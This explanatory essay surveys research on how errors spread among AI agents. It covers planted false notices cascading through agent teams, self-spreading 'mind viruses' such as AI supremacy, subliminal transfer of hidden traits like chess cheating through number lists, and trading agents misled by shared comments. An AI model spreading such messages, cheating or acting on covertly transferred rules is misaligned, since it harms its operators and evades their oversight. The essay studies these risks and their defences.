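In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested conformity by asking people to compare the lengths of lines after his confederates had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group in about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as the human baseline for a test in which a model sees seven other participants give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses sentences with a missing word, because filling the gap is close to what language models learn in training. Conformity in its tests depended on which answer the group gave, so a model's overall conformity rate is a poor guide to whether it will accept a particular error.

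Tests of conformity in language models may not measure social influence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity they record would occur even if the answer were presented without a speaker. If so, a wrong answer can sway a model simply by appearing in its input, and hiding who gave it would offer little protection.

### The reproduction number

Conformity tests end with one agent's answer, but how far a mistake spreads depends on how many others that agent then influences. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of systems that pick up the faulty pattern from one affected system. If an affected agent reaches *c* others before someone corrects it, and each of them adopts the pattern with probability *p*, then *R* = *pc*. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI agents, states that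 a pattern tends to grow when each affected agent interacts with more than 1/*p* others, which is equivalent to *R* > 1.

Suppose each agent that reads about the purchasing agent's rule on quick replies has a 30% chance of accepting it. If every affected agent writes to three others, *R* is 0.9. A hundred affected agents then convince 90 more, who convince 81, and the spread eventually dies out, but only after affecting 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000, agents in total. If every affected agent writes to five others, *R* is 1.5, and each original case leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round alone.

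A spread can die out by chance even when *R* exceeds one. All five readers may ignore the first note, and with these numbers a spread that starts from a single agent dies out about 32% of the time. Growth also can't continue indefinitely, because more notes reach agents that have already adopted the rule. Once a third of all agents have adopted it, each affected agent convinces fewer than one new agent on average.

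### Hearing the same thing several times

The calculation so far gives each agent one chance to adopt the rule, but an agent may hear it from several sources. If three sources each have a 30% chance of convincing an agent, it resists all three with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and adopts the rule with probability of about 66%. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build their model of spread on this formula in *From Spark to Fire*, a study of errors in small teams of agents.

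The formula assumes that each source has an independent chance of convincing the agent. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small language model how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. When two of ten accounts had shared the post, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

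Many sharers were more persuasive together than their separate effects imply. If each sharer had an independent chance of convincing the model, and two together convinced it at most 1% of the time, 20 would convince it at most about 10% of the time. The share of contacts also mattered, but it was 20% in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

When Baumann and Starnini placed 1,000 such agents in networks, a post spread widely only if enough agents had shared it at the start. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the tipping point for reaching at least half of all agents ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post. An error planted in one agent as a test could therefore die out, even though the same error would spread widely if more agents started with it. A flaw in a shared base model could produce the error in many deployments at once and so start it above the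 tipping point. This inference goes beyond the experiment, which used a single model, instructed it to seek engagement and measured sharing instead of belief.

### One planted error in six kinds of team

Xie and colleagues combined repeated exposure with correction. In their model, β is the chance per round that an affected agent convinces an agent that reads its output, and δ is the chance per round that an affected agent drops the error. The model represents the network by ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. In a group of five where everyone reads everyone else, ρ is 4. A few cases grow into many if βρ > δ. Since an affected agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average, the ratio βρ/δ serves as the reproduction number.

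This condition can mislead in a short chain, where an error can reach the last agent without growing. If each agent reads only the one before it, ρ is zero and the condition rules out growth, because each agent can convince at most one other. In a trial that used a meaningless codeword instead of an error, the codeword reached about 92% of the agents in a chain of five.

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents with six common software frameworks. They gave the agent that starts each team's work a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The notice also spread in teams that had a reviewer.

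The team's structure affected how the error spread. It moved one step at a time along chains and reached everyone within three steps where all agents shared one conversation. In teams with a coordinator, how far the error spread depended on where it started, which an average reproduction number doesn't show. An error planted in the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks tested, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the coordinator had to accept it before it could spread further.

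Adoption was near-total partly because the notice was in the first agent's system instructions, the standing orders from its operator, which agents have good reason to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the team's final product, although it did in 46.7% of runs in one combination of framework and task. When they added false signs of authority or urgency to the same claim, it reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

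One proposed defence is a program that checks messages between agents. It breaks each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and sends any that contradict them back to the sender for correction. The least strict setting labels the remaining claims as unverified and lets them through. The middle setting checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks them all against a knowledge base.

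On average, the final product stayed free of the planted error in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs under the three settings, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used 2.7 times as much text processing per usable result as the lightest. Some cases in LangGraph were much worse than these averages. The lightest setting kept only 58% of final products clean when the claim had false authority, and the strictest kept only 77% clean when the claim was a false security warning.

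Detection alone barely helped. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the ability to block or return a claim, 3% of final products were clean, compared with 2% without any defence. Blocking too much can make results unusable: a rival guard that judged whole messages kept 79% of final products clean, but only 11% of runs gave a clean and usable result. The proposed defence judges each claim separately, which preserves the rest of the message, but it needs a trustworthy reference. Xie and colleagues built theirs for the tasks at hand. The five firms have no agreed record of which suppliers are reliable, and if they all relied on one checker, its errors would become a common cause of failure.

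### Ideas that ask to be passed on

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied what they call mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead an agent to behave in ways that get other agents to adopt them too. Unlike most mistakes, mind viruses contain a request to spread them. The team used an automated search to find versions that spread well, so their results show how well selected messages can spread, not how well ordinary ones do. They also concentrated on open persuasion, although agents can influence one another through text that seems unrelated to what it transmits.

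In one setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One of them had one of four ideas in its instructions and could only send messages. Two of the ideas were fairly benign, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, and two were harmful, the supremacy of one country and of AI. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted another agent as affected only if its own memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. The benign ideas spread among agents built on nearly all the models. AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low when the first agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

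In the other setting, a chain of brief meetings, two agents exchanged messages, and the software then erased their conversation but kept their files. Each newly affected agent went on to meet agents that had not yet seen the message. Messages that called for an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, spread at a nearly constant rate from one meeting to the next. Agents that had saved the message in a file that formed part of their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mainly because the latter often failed to mention it. By the 1/*p* rule, each affected agent must meet about two new agents in the first case, and six in the second, for the message to reach a growing number of agents.

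Models differed in their resistance, and capability does not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, and even the agent that started with one in its instructions refused to pass it on. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This complicates the finding by Hashemi and colleagues that more capable models herd less, although that finding concerns responses to popularity counts, not requests to spread a message.

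Ideas also changed as agents retold them. One chain began with an appeal for AI rights and ended with a vague promise that minds would treat one another as real. The later version spread just as well, but an operator searching for the original wording would have missed it.

A short warning was the most effective defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agents not to comply with them. The action messages then stopped spreading, and some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the message from their files. The search program then tried more than 150 new messages against the warning, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only model, and none spread beyond a single agent. This is probably because a message must include an explicit request to pass it on if it is to survive several meetings, and the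 warned agents had been told to look for such requests.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also somewhat reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts that seemed intended to start such a spread, but a few accounts had written most of the related posts, and the copying largely stopped when those accounts stopped. The researchers began by searching for explicit requests to repeat or save something, so they could not have found a false belief that spread without one.

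### From planted errors to natural ones

An experiment with a planted error measures how far the error spreads, but not how often agents produce such errors. The probability of a cascade depends on both. Some features of these experiments also make spread more likely than it would be in practice. Xie and colleagues gave their notice the authority of an operator's instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues selected messages for their ability to spread, and they also found that agents with tasks to do spread the messages less than idle ones, largely because the work distracted them.

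The purchasing agent's rule about quick replies does not look harmful, so a model's training to refuse harmful requests would not stop it. The rule also contains no request to pass it on, so the warning would not apply. Unlike an arbitrary planted error, a natural one has already convinced a model. Since models often choose the same wrong answers, a reviewer built on the same or a similar model may accept the error more readily than the planting experiments suggest. Part of that agreement would be common-cause failure.

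*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* includes a comparison that is closer to natural conditions, because it involves no false statement. One agent described a risk in hedged words such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", and the agents that received this description tended to treat the risk as a hidden danger. They refused applications 23% more often than when they received the same data in neutral wording.

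## How a learned pattern passes through training data

A misleading message affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context, the text the model is working from at that moment. If the lender deletes the purchasing agent's note from the credit agent's context, the note has no further effect. Training, however, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. A pattern in the weights returns in every new conversation, and deleting text from the context does not remove it.

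The purchasing agent leaves records, such as orders and ratings of suppliers, which the manufacturer publishes, stores or sells. The insurer buys them, throws out the badly formatted ones and trains its claims agent on the rest. Training makes the claims agent more likely to write what the purchasing agent wrote, including "reliable" beside every quick supplier's name. Correcting the purchasing agent later does not change the claims agent, so the insurer has to find the bad records and retrain the claims agent from an earlier version, or train it on new examples that counteract them.

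One training run can also affect far more deployments than one message can. If the insurer licenses its claims model to forty other insurers, all forty receive the rule at once. The error reached the first insurer through a cascade, but the other forty fail together from a common cause, the shared model, so cutting the links among them would not help.

In this example, the insurer could find the problem by comparing the ratings with delivery records. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a pattern can also pass through data in which a reader would find no trace of it. Most of these experiments used small models and are reported in preprints.

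### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training.

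The effect ranges from none to very large. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favored wolves in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. With the model's usual instructions, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more by changing the training settings.

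Number lists give the clearest evidence of a hidden signal. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a second model filters out answers that hint at the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found subtle hints often remained, and people could identify them by reading the data. Careful filtering might stop that kind of transfer, but a list of numbers contains no such hints to remove. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to trace such a failure to a single model. The cut-off test would still apply in principle, but an investigator would have to suspect the right data set before repeating the training without it.

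### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to the activations, pushes the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector as

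*v* = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral instruction.

Adding *v* to the model's activations makes it favour cats. It also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to write, in a way that depends on the model's internal details. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves this change in the lists of numbers. A student with the same internals can imitate the lists by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which makes it favour cats too. In a different base model, the shift that best reproduces the lists may have nothing to do with cats.

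When Blank and colleagues removed *v* from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Undoing the corresponding shift in the trained student removed over half of its new preference, so a single vector accounts for much but not all of the effect. The vectors also predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences.

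A shared base model makes transfer much easier but may not be necessary. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though these models had not had the further training that produces a chat assistant. Choosing a different base model therefore gives a buyer some protection but does not guarantee that a pattern won't transfer.

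If the five firms' agents share a base model, they tend to make the same mistakes. Subliminal learning suggests that they may also be more easily influenced by one another's data. If the purchasing and claims agents descend from the same model, the insurer could remove every statement about suppliers from the logs and still pass on a preference about them.

More pairs of agents share a base model when the market is more concentrated. If base model *i* underlies a share *s*ᵢ of all deployments, two deployments picked at random share a base with probability Σ*s*ᵢ². With five equally popular base models, this probability is 20%. If one has 60% of the market and the other four have 10% each, it is 40%.

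### Is the effect an artefact of the training method?

Firms often adapt a base model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is cheaper than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA leaves each original table of weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a smaller correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow tables, *r* is their rank and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts only 8,000.

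Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), in which AI agents ran the experiments, also reported that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased.

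Feng and colleagues traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too.

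These experiments conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. All three teams found no transfer under full fine-tuning with up to about 26,000 lists. The larger data set shows that this was too little data and that LoRA is not essential. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports that students trained with full fine-tuning on a cat-loving teacher's output generated cats more often than the original model did. The teams still disagree about optimisers, the procedures that use errors to adjust a model's weights. Blank and colleagues could not obtain transfer with the simplest optimiser, but Feng and colleagues did with 100,000 different lists, though not by repeating 10,000.

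Feng and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how easily the student can memorise its data. A student with many adjustable weights and few lists can learn each list separately. With more lists or fewer adjustable weights, learning the general tendency behind the lists becomes simpler, and that tendency includes the preference. Consistent with this, penalties on large weight changes strengthened transfer, as did adding new lists. Showing high-rank students the same 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than showing them 25,800 different lists twice. An insurer that adapts a purchased model with LoRA on a large set of logs would be working in conditions that favour transfer.

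This dispute does not affect another finding by Nief and colleagues, that the student's preference appeared mainly when the test used the same standing instructions as the training. For the student that preferred wolves, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the experimenters left those instructions out. An insurer could therefore miss a preference when testing its claims agent, only for it to appear once the agent runs with other instructions. Direct questions can also fail to reveal a preference. Feng and colleagues note that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

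### From favourite animals to skills and rules

A liking for cats is much simpler than a rule such as "if a supplier replies quickly, treat it as reliable". *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex patterns could pass between copies of one base model.

Researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests and removed any text about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%. When training adjusted only one part of the network in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. A student built on a different base model learned nothing measurable.

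Another teacher had learned to answer in French only if the prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, students answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none of the others. This is closer to the purchasing agent's rule because the students learned a condition as well as a behaviour. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

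The French and chess students had more information than a buyer of ordinary logs would have. They trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words or numbers, whereas logs usually record only what the teacher wrote. Transferring the French rule through written output alone took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rule appeared in only 8.5% of the relevant answers at the end of training. A developer that trains a small model on its own larger one has the probabilities, so its models are more exposed than the insurer's. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible but do not establish how often it occurs in commercial training.

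The steering-vector account doesn't fully explain these results. One student learned to predict the outputs of a small, arbitrary mathematical function, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation in them. A steering vector trained directly on the task scored 39%. On inputs halfway between those used in training, the vector's score fell to 11%, but the student's fell only to 29%. Blank and colleagues had based their account on teachers that received their preferences mainly through instructions, so the newer results limit the account's scope but don't overturn it.

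Students can also acquire a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training on a teacher with trait *z* raised the probability of another answer *z′*:

SL(*z*, *z′*) = average over questions of log[probability of *z′* after training / probability before]

Zhao and Zhong examined 900 cases, each with 30 possible answers. In 678 of them, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a student trained on the output of a teacher that favored vermilion shifted slightly toward vermilion but much more toward red. The teacher's trait gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% if the gains had been unrelated to it, so the transfer is real but imprecise. Zhao and Zhong tested only teachers and students that started from the same model. If the same imprecision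 affects business rules, an insurer that checks its claims agent for trust in quick replies might miss a related habit, such as trusting any claim with complete forms.

### The same kind of influence without training

Hidden influence can also pass through messages while the weights stay fixed. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) placed six agents built on the same model in a chain. They instructed the first to favour a certain number and spread its enthusiasm for it. Favouring that number also made the model more likely to name a particular animal. The other five agents had ordinary instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that agents openly urged on one another, whereas no message in this experiment mentioned the animal, after the researchers excluded the fewer than 1% of conversations in which it came up.

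Talking about any number changed the agents' favourite animals, so the selected numbers should be compared with randomly chosen ones. With the selected numbers, the first agent named lions as its favourite 20 times as often, on average, as with random numbers, and the sixth agent did so about twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant in the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

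The effect on the agents' accuracy was small. In a separate test with three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers selected to make answers more truthful with numbers selected to make them less truthful. The average difference in correct answers was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, by 4 to 8 points, whichever numbers the agents discussed.

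This influence lasts only while the messages remain in the agents' context. It also depends on the agents sharing a model, because the link between a number and an animal differs from one model to another. But if an operator later trains a model on the conversation, the influence might enter that model's weights. Weckbecker and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

### When models train on models, again and again

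As more published text comes from language models, developers may train each new generation partly on the output of earlier ones. This can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. It can happen even if no earlier model is faulty, because each generation learns from only a sample of what its predecessor could have produced, and rare cases can drop out by chance.

Suppose that one real purchasing record in 1,000 shows a quick supplier failing to deliver. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such failure. If a model trained on a sample without one can reproduce only what was in its training data, its output will contain no such failures, and models trained only on that output will lack this evidence against the purchasing agent's rule. If each generation is also trained on 1,000 new records of real deliveries, each new set has a 63% chance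 of including at least one such failure.

Variety declines when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose people give two answers to a question equally often, and each generation learns the frequencies of the two answers from 100 examples written by the one before. The chance that two outputs of the same model differ is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/100 each generation, so it falls from 50% to about 18% after 100 generations. If people write 10% of the examples in each generation, the chance settles at about 47%.

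Collapse can also make different systems more alike, depending on where their data come from. Suppose two developers each train only on their own models' output. Both lines of models lose variety, but which answer each line keeps is random. Outputs from the two lines still agree half the time on average, however many generations have passed. If both developers train on the same 100 examples in each generation, their models keep and lose the same answers, and after 100 generations their outputs agree about 82% of the time.

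Real models may converge even without a shared data set, because developers often set them to favour their most probable answers. Separate lines of models would then tend to drop the same rare cases, such as the quick supplier with no stock. Fresh records of actual deliveries would help whether or not the models share data, provided that the records came from people or sensors rather than another purchasing agent.

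## How prices carry one system's error to the others

Trading systems can affect one another through prices, without the messages or training records that an operator could inspect. Two investment firms may use agents from rival developers, keep their data apart and never communicate, yet when one agent sells a stock, the price falls and the other agent's holdings of it lose value. The second agent may then sell because it treats the fall as a sign that another trader has bad news about the company. It may also be forced to sell if it trades with borrowed money and its lender demands repayment once losses pass a limit.

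Reading prices as information is often reasonable, and an accurate price even prevents the simplest kind of herding. Suppose the agents in the earlier line, whose private signals are each right two times in three, now trade a share that will be worth $1 if a company is sound and nothing if it is not. The price always equals the probability that the company is sound, given all earlier trades. After the first two agents buy, the price is 80 cents. A third agent with an unfavourable signal puts the probability at two thirds, so it considers the share overpriced and sells. Its trade reveals its signal, so no information cascade begins. But this works only if the price moves by exactly the right amount after each trade, and in practice a forced sale can lower a price as much as an informed one.

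### One round with ten agents

Suppose ten agents trade a share that costs $100 and is really worth $120, and each can buy or sell one share per round. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulate a market with this rule:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

The factor δ is larger in a thin market, where orders move the price more. Suppose δ is $5. If all ten agents read the value correctly, they all buy, and the price rises by 5 × 10/10 to $105. If six are misled into thinking that the share is worth only $80, six sell and four buy, and the price falls by 5 × 2/10 to $99. The price has moved away from the true value even though four agents read that value correctly.

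In the next round, the price fall itself causes a sale. One of the four informed agents bought with borrowed money and must sell if the price drops below $99.50, even though it still values the share at $120. Seven agents now sell and three buy, and the price falls to $97, which may force another borrower to sell. Only the seventh agent's sale passes the cut-off test for a cascade, because that agent would have kept buying if the price had not fallen. The other six were wrong before the price moved.

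How often the price falls depends on whether the agents are misled together. If each is misled 30% of the time, independently of the others, the price falls in only 4.7% of rounds, when at least six of the ten are misled. If a single source misleads all of them or none, the price falls in 30% of rounds, by $5 each time. In both cases the price rises by an average of $2 in the first round, so comparing only averages would not reveal the difference.

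### August 2007 and the Flash Crash

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums within days. Their rules came from patterns in past data, so the funds were learning systems, though much simpler than today's. They bought shares their rules rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

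In their 2007 paper *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tested a simple strategy of this kind on public prices. The strategy lost almost 7% from 7 to 9 August and regained most of that on the 10th. The broad market rose on the first two of those days, so a general fall in prices cannot explain the losses. Borrowing made them worse. A fund with positions worth four times its capital would have lost over a quarter of that capital in three days.

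Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Such a fund would have sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short. Both kinds of trade moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. As those funds reduced their positions to limit losses, they moved prices further.

If this account is right, the episode passes the cut-off test, because the other funds would not have lost money that week without the first fund's sales. Their similar strategies made them vulnerable, much as a shared base model made the claims agent receptive to the purchasing agent's note. But if losses on mortgages forced several funds to sell at the same time, the first sales had a common cause, and only the later sales belong to a cascade. Khandani and Lo worked from prices and could not see which fund sold first, so they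 offered their account as a hypothesis.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within the hour. According to a report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

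The program and the traders therefore influenced each other through volume as well as price. According to the official account, prices would not have collapsed that afternoon without the program. A fairer version of the test would keep the investor in the market but use a program that slowed down as prices fell. The traders may have had no fault to correct. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun compared trading records from that day with those from the previous three and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Rules that worked on ordinary days helped to produce a crash when a large enough sale arrived. Because the selling program followed a fixed instruction, the episode is evidence about coupling through a market, not about the spread of a learned pattern.

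### Whether more capable models trade alike

Ross and colleagues, including Lo, examined whether traders built on language models behave alike. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations that varied in the gap between price and value, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they averaged five answers per situation and calculated how strongly its orders followed the gap. They then took the part of each order that the gap did not explain and measured how closely these remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

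The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with a ranking based on users' votes. Capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with the first measure and 47.5% with the second, but the shared provider was not significant with either. Averaging the models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By the variance floor described earlier, averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

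The reported p-values of 0.001 or less are probably too small, because the regression treats the 21 pairs of models as independent. Each model appears in six pairs, so one small model that trades erratically can lower six correlations at once. The effective sample size is closer to seven than to 21. A better test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often the shuffled scores produced a relationship at least as strong as the reported one.

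The result for providers is weaker still. Although the experiment had seven models, the paper lists capability scores for eight, two from each of four providers. If the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, whichever model was left out. Three pairs are too few to show that a shared provider makes no difference, and Kim and colleagues did find a difference when they compared far more models. Capability scores can also be uncertain. On the same list, GPT-5.4-nano has the second-lowest score on the knowledge test but the third-highest in the users' ranking.

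Weaker models might also correlate less because their answers vary more between runs. Averaging five answers removes only some of that noise, and the rest lowers any correlation. A correlated remainder also need not be a shared mistake. Two models that give sensible weight to analysts' opinions will depart from the price gap in the same direction, and Ross and colleagues accept that such departures can be well reasoned.

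### The same agreement with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which agents built on a single model traded alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. Over 100 rounds, the true value started at $100, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Each agent saw the price and a noisy estimate of the value. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced noise traders.

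With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was larger for models with higher capability scores because they placed smaller orders in response to the same gap. The agents' agreement was useful here, as it was when all ten agents in the example bought.

In a second set of simulations, every agent also read eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments mixed ordinary good and bad news, the agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did, and every order they placed moved the price towards that value. When all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, the pricing error grew with the agents' share of the market. With no noise traders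 left, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Under these misleading comments, 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards its true value.

These simulations show how much damage a shared error can do, but they are weaker evidence of how easily agents would come to share one. An agent that followed the comments exactly would value a $120 share at about $92 to $96 and sell it at any higher price. The result therefore partly measures how well the agents followed an instruction. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, may have traded in the wrong direction most often because it followed the instruction best. Each condition also had only three runs, compared with five in the simulations without comments.

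The paper's two main findings, that capable models correlate more and that shared misinformation distorts prices, come from separate experiments. Each simulated market contained only one language model, so correlation between different models played no part in the pricing errors. The misleading comments are also not a clear case of a cascade. They reached every agent directly, and the market added the resulting mistakes together. Most agents would presumably have sold even if they had seen no effect of the others' orders.

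A calculation by Ross and colleagues suggests how much a mixture of models might help. They divide the unexplained part of an order into a component shared by agents of the same model family, one shared by all agents because they face the same conditions, and one specific to each agent. If these have variances of 3, 2 and 5, the correlation is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 between two agents of the same family and 2/10 = 0.2 between two from different families. A mixture of models cannot remove the component shared by all agents. Misleading news that everyone reads increases this component, as do identical starting portfolios, because agents then run out of cash or shares at similar times.

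### When copies of one model disagree

Investors can harm one another even without a market price, for example when many withdraw money from the same fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin on the European Central Bank's website, found that two kinds of AI investor behaved very differently in this situation. One kind used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and the other used a language model.

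Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the bulletin, describe a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to redeem their shares early. An investor who redeems receives $1. To pay it, the fund must sell assets worth $1.25, because it has to sell them quickly, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

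where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives $1.20 if nobody redeems but only $0.79 if the other 29 all do. It is therefore best to stay if the others stay and to redeem if they redeem. This is the case only for θ between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range, everyone should redeem, and above it, everyone should stay.

A Q-learning agent estimates what each choice pays. In this experiment, each new estimate was 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. After 500,000 practice rounds, the agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default, so that the fund earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who had stayed. Although this left the expected payoff unchanged, the agents all redeemed even at some values of θ above 0.77,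 where staying was best whatever the others did.

The agents redeemed because of how they learned from losses. At θ = 0.8, staying pays $1.60 on average if nobody redeems. Each default reduces an agent's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, so five in a row lower it from $1.60 to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems, and because it experiments less as training continues, it has few chances to discover its mistake. Defaults are a common cause of redemptions, since everyone who stayed has the same bad experience. But agents also affect each other, because each redemption lowers the payoff from staying and gives the others more reason to redeem.

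Smaller losses weakened the effect. When investors who stayed recovered $0.75 per dollar in a default, with the average return unchanged, the agents no longer redeemed in the range where staying was always best. Slower learning delayed the rush to redeem but did not remove its cause.

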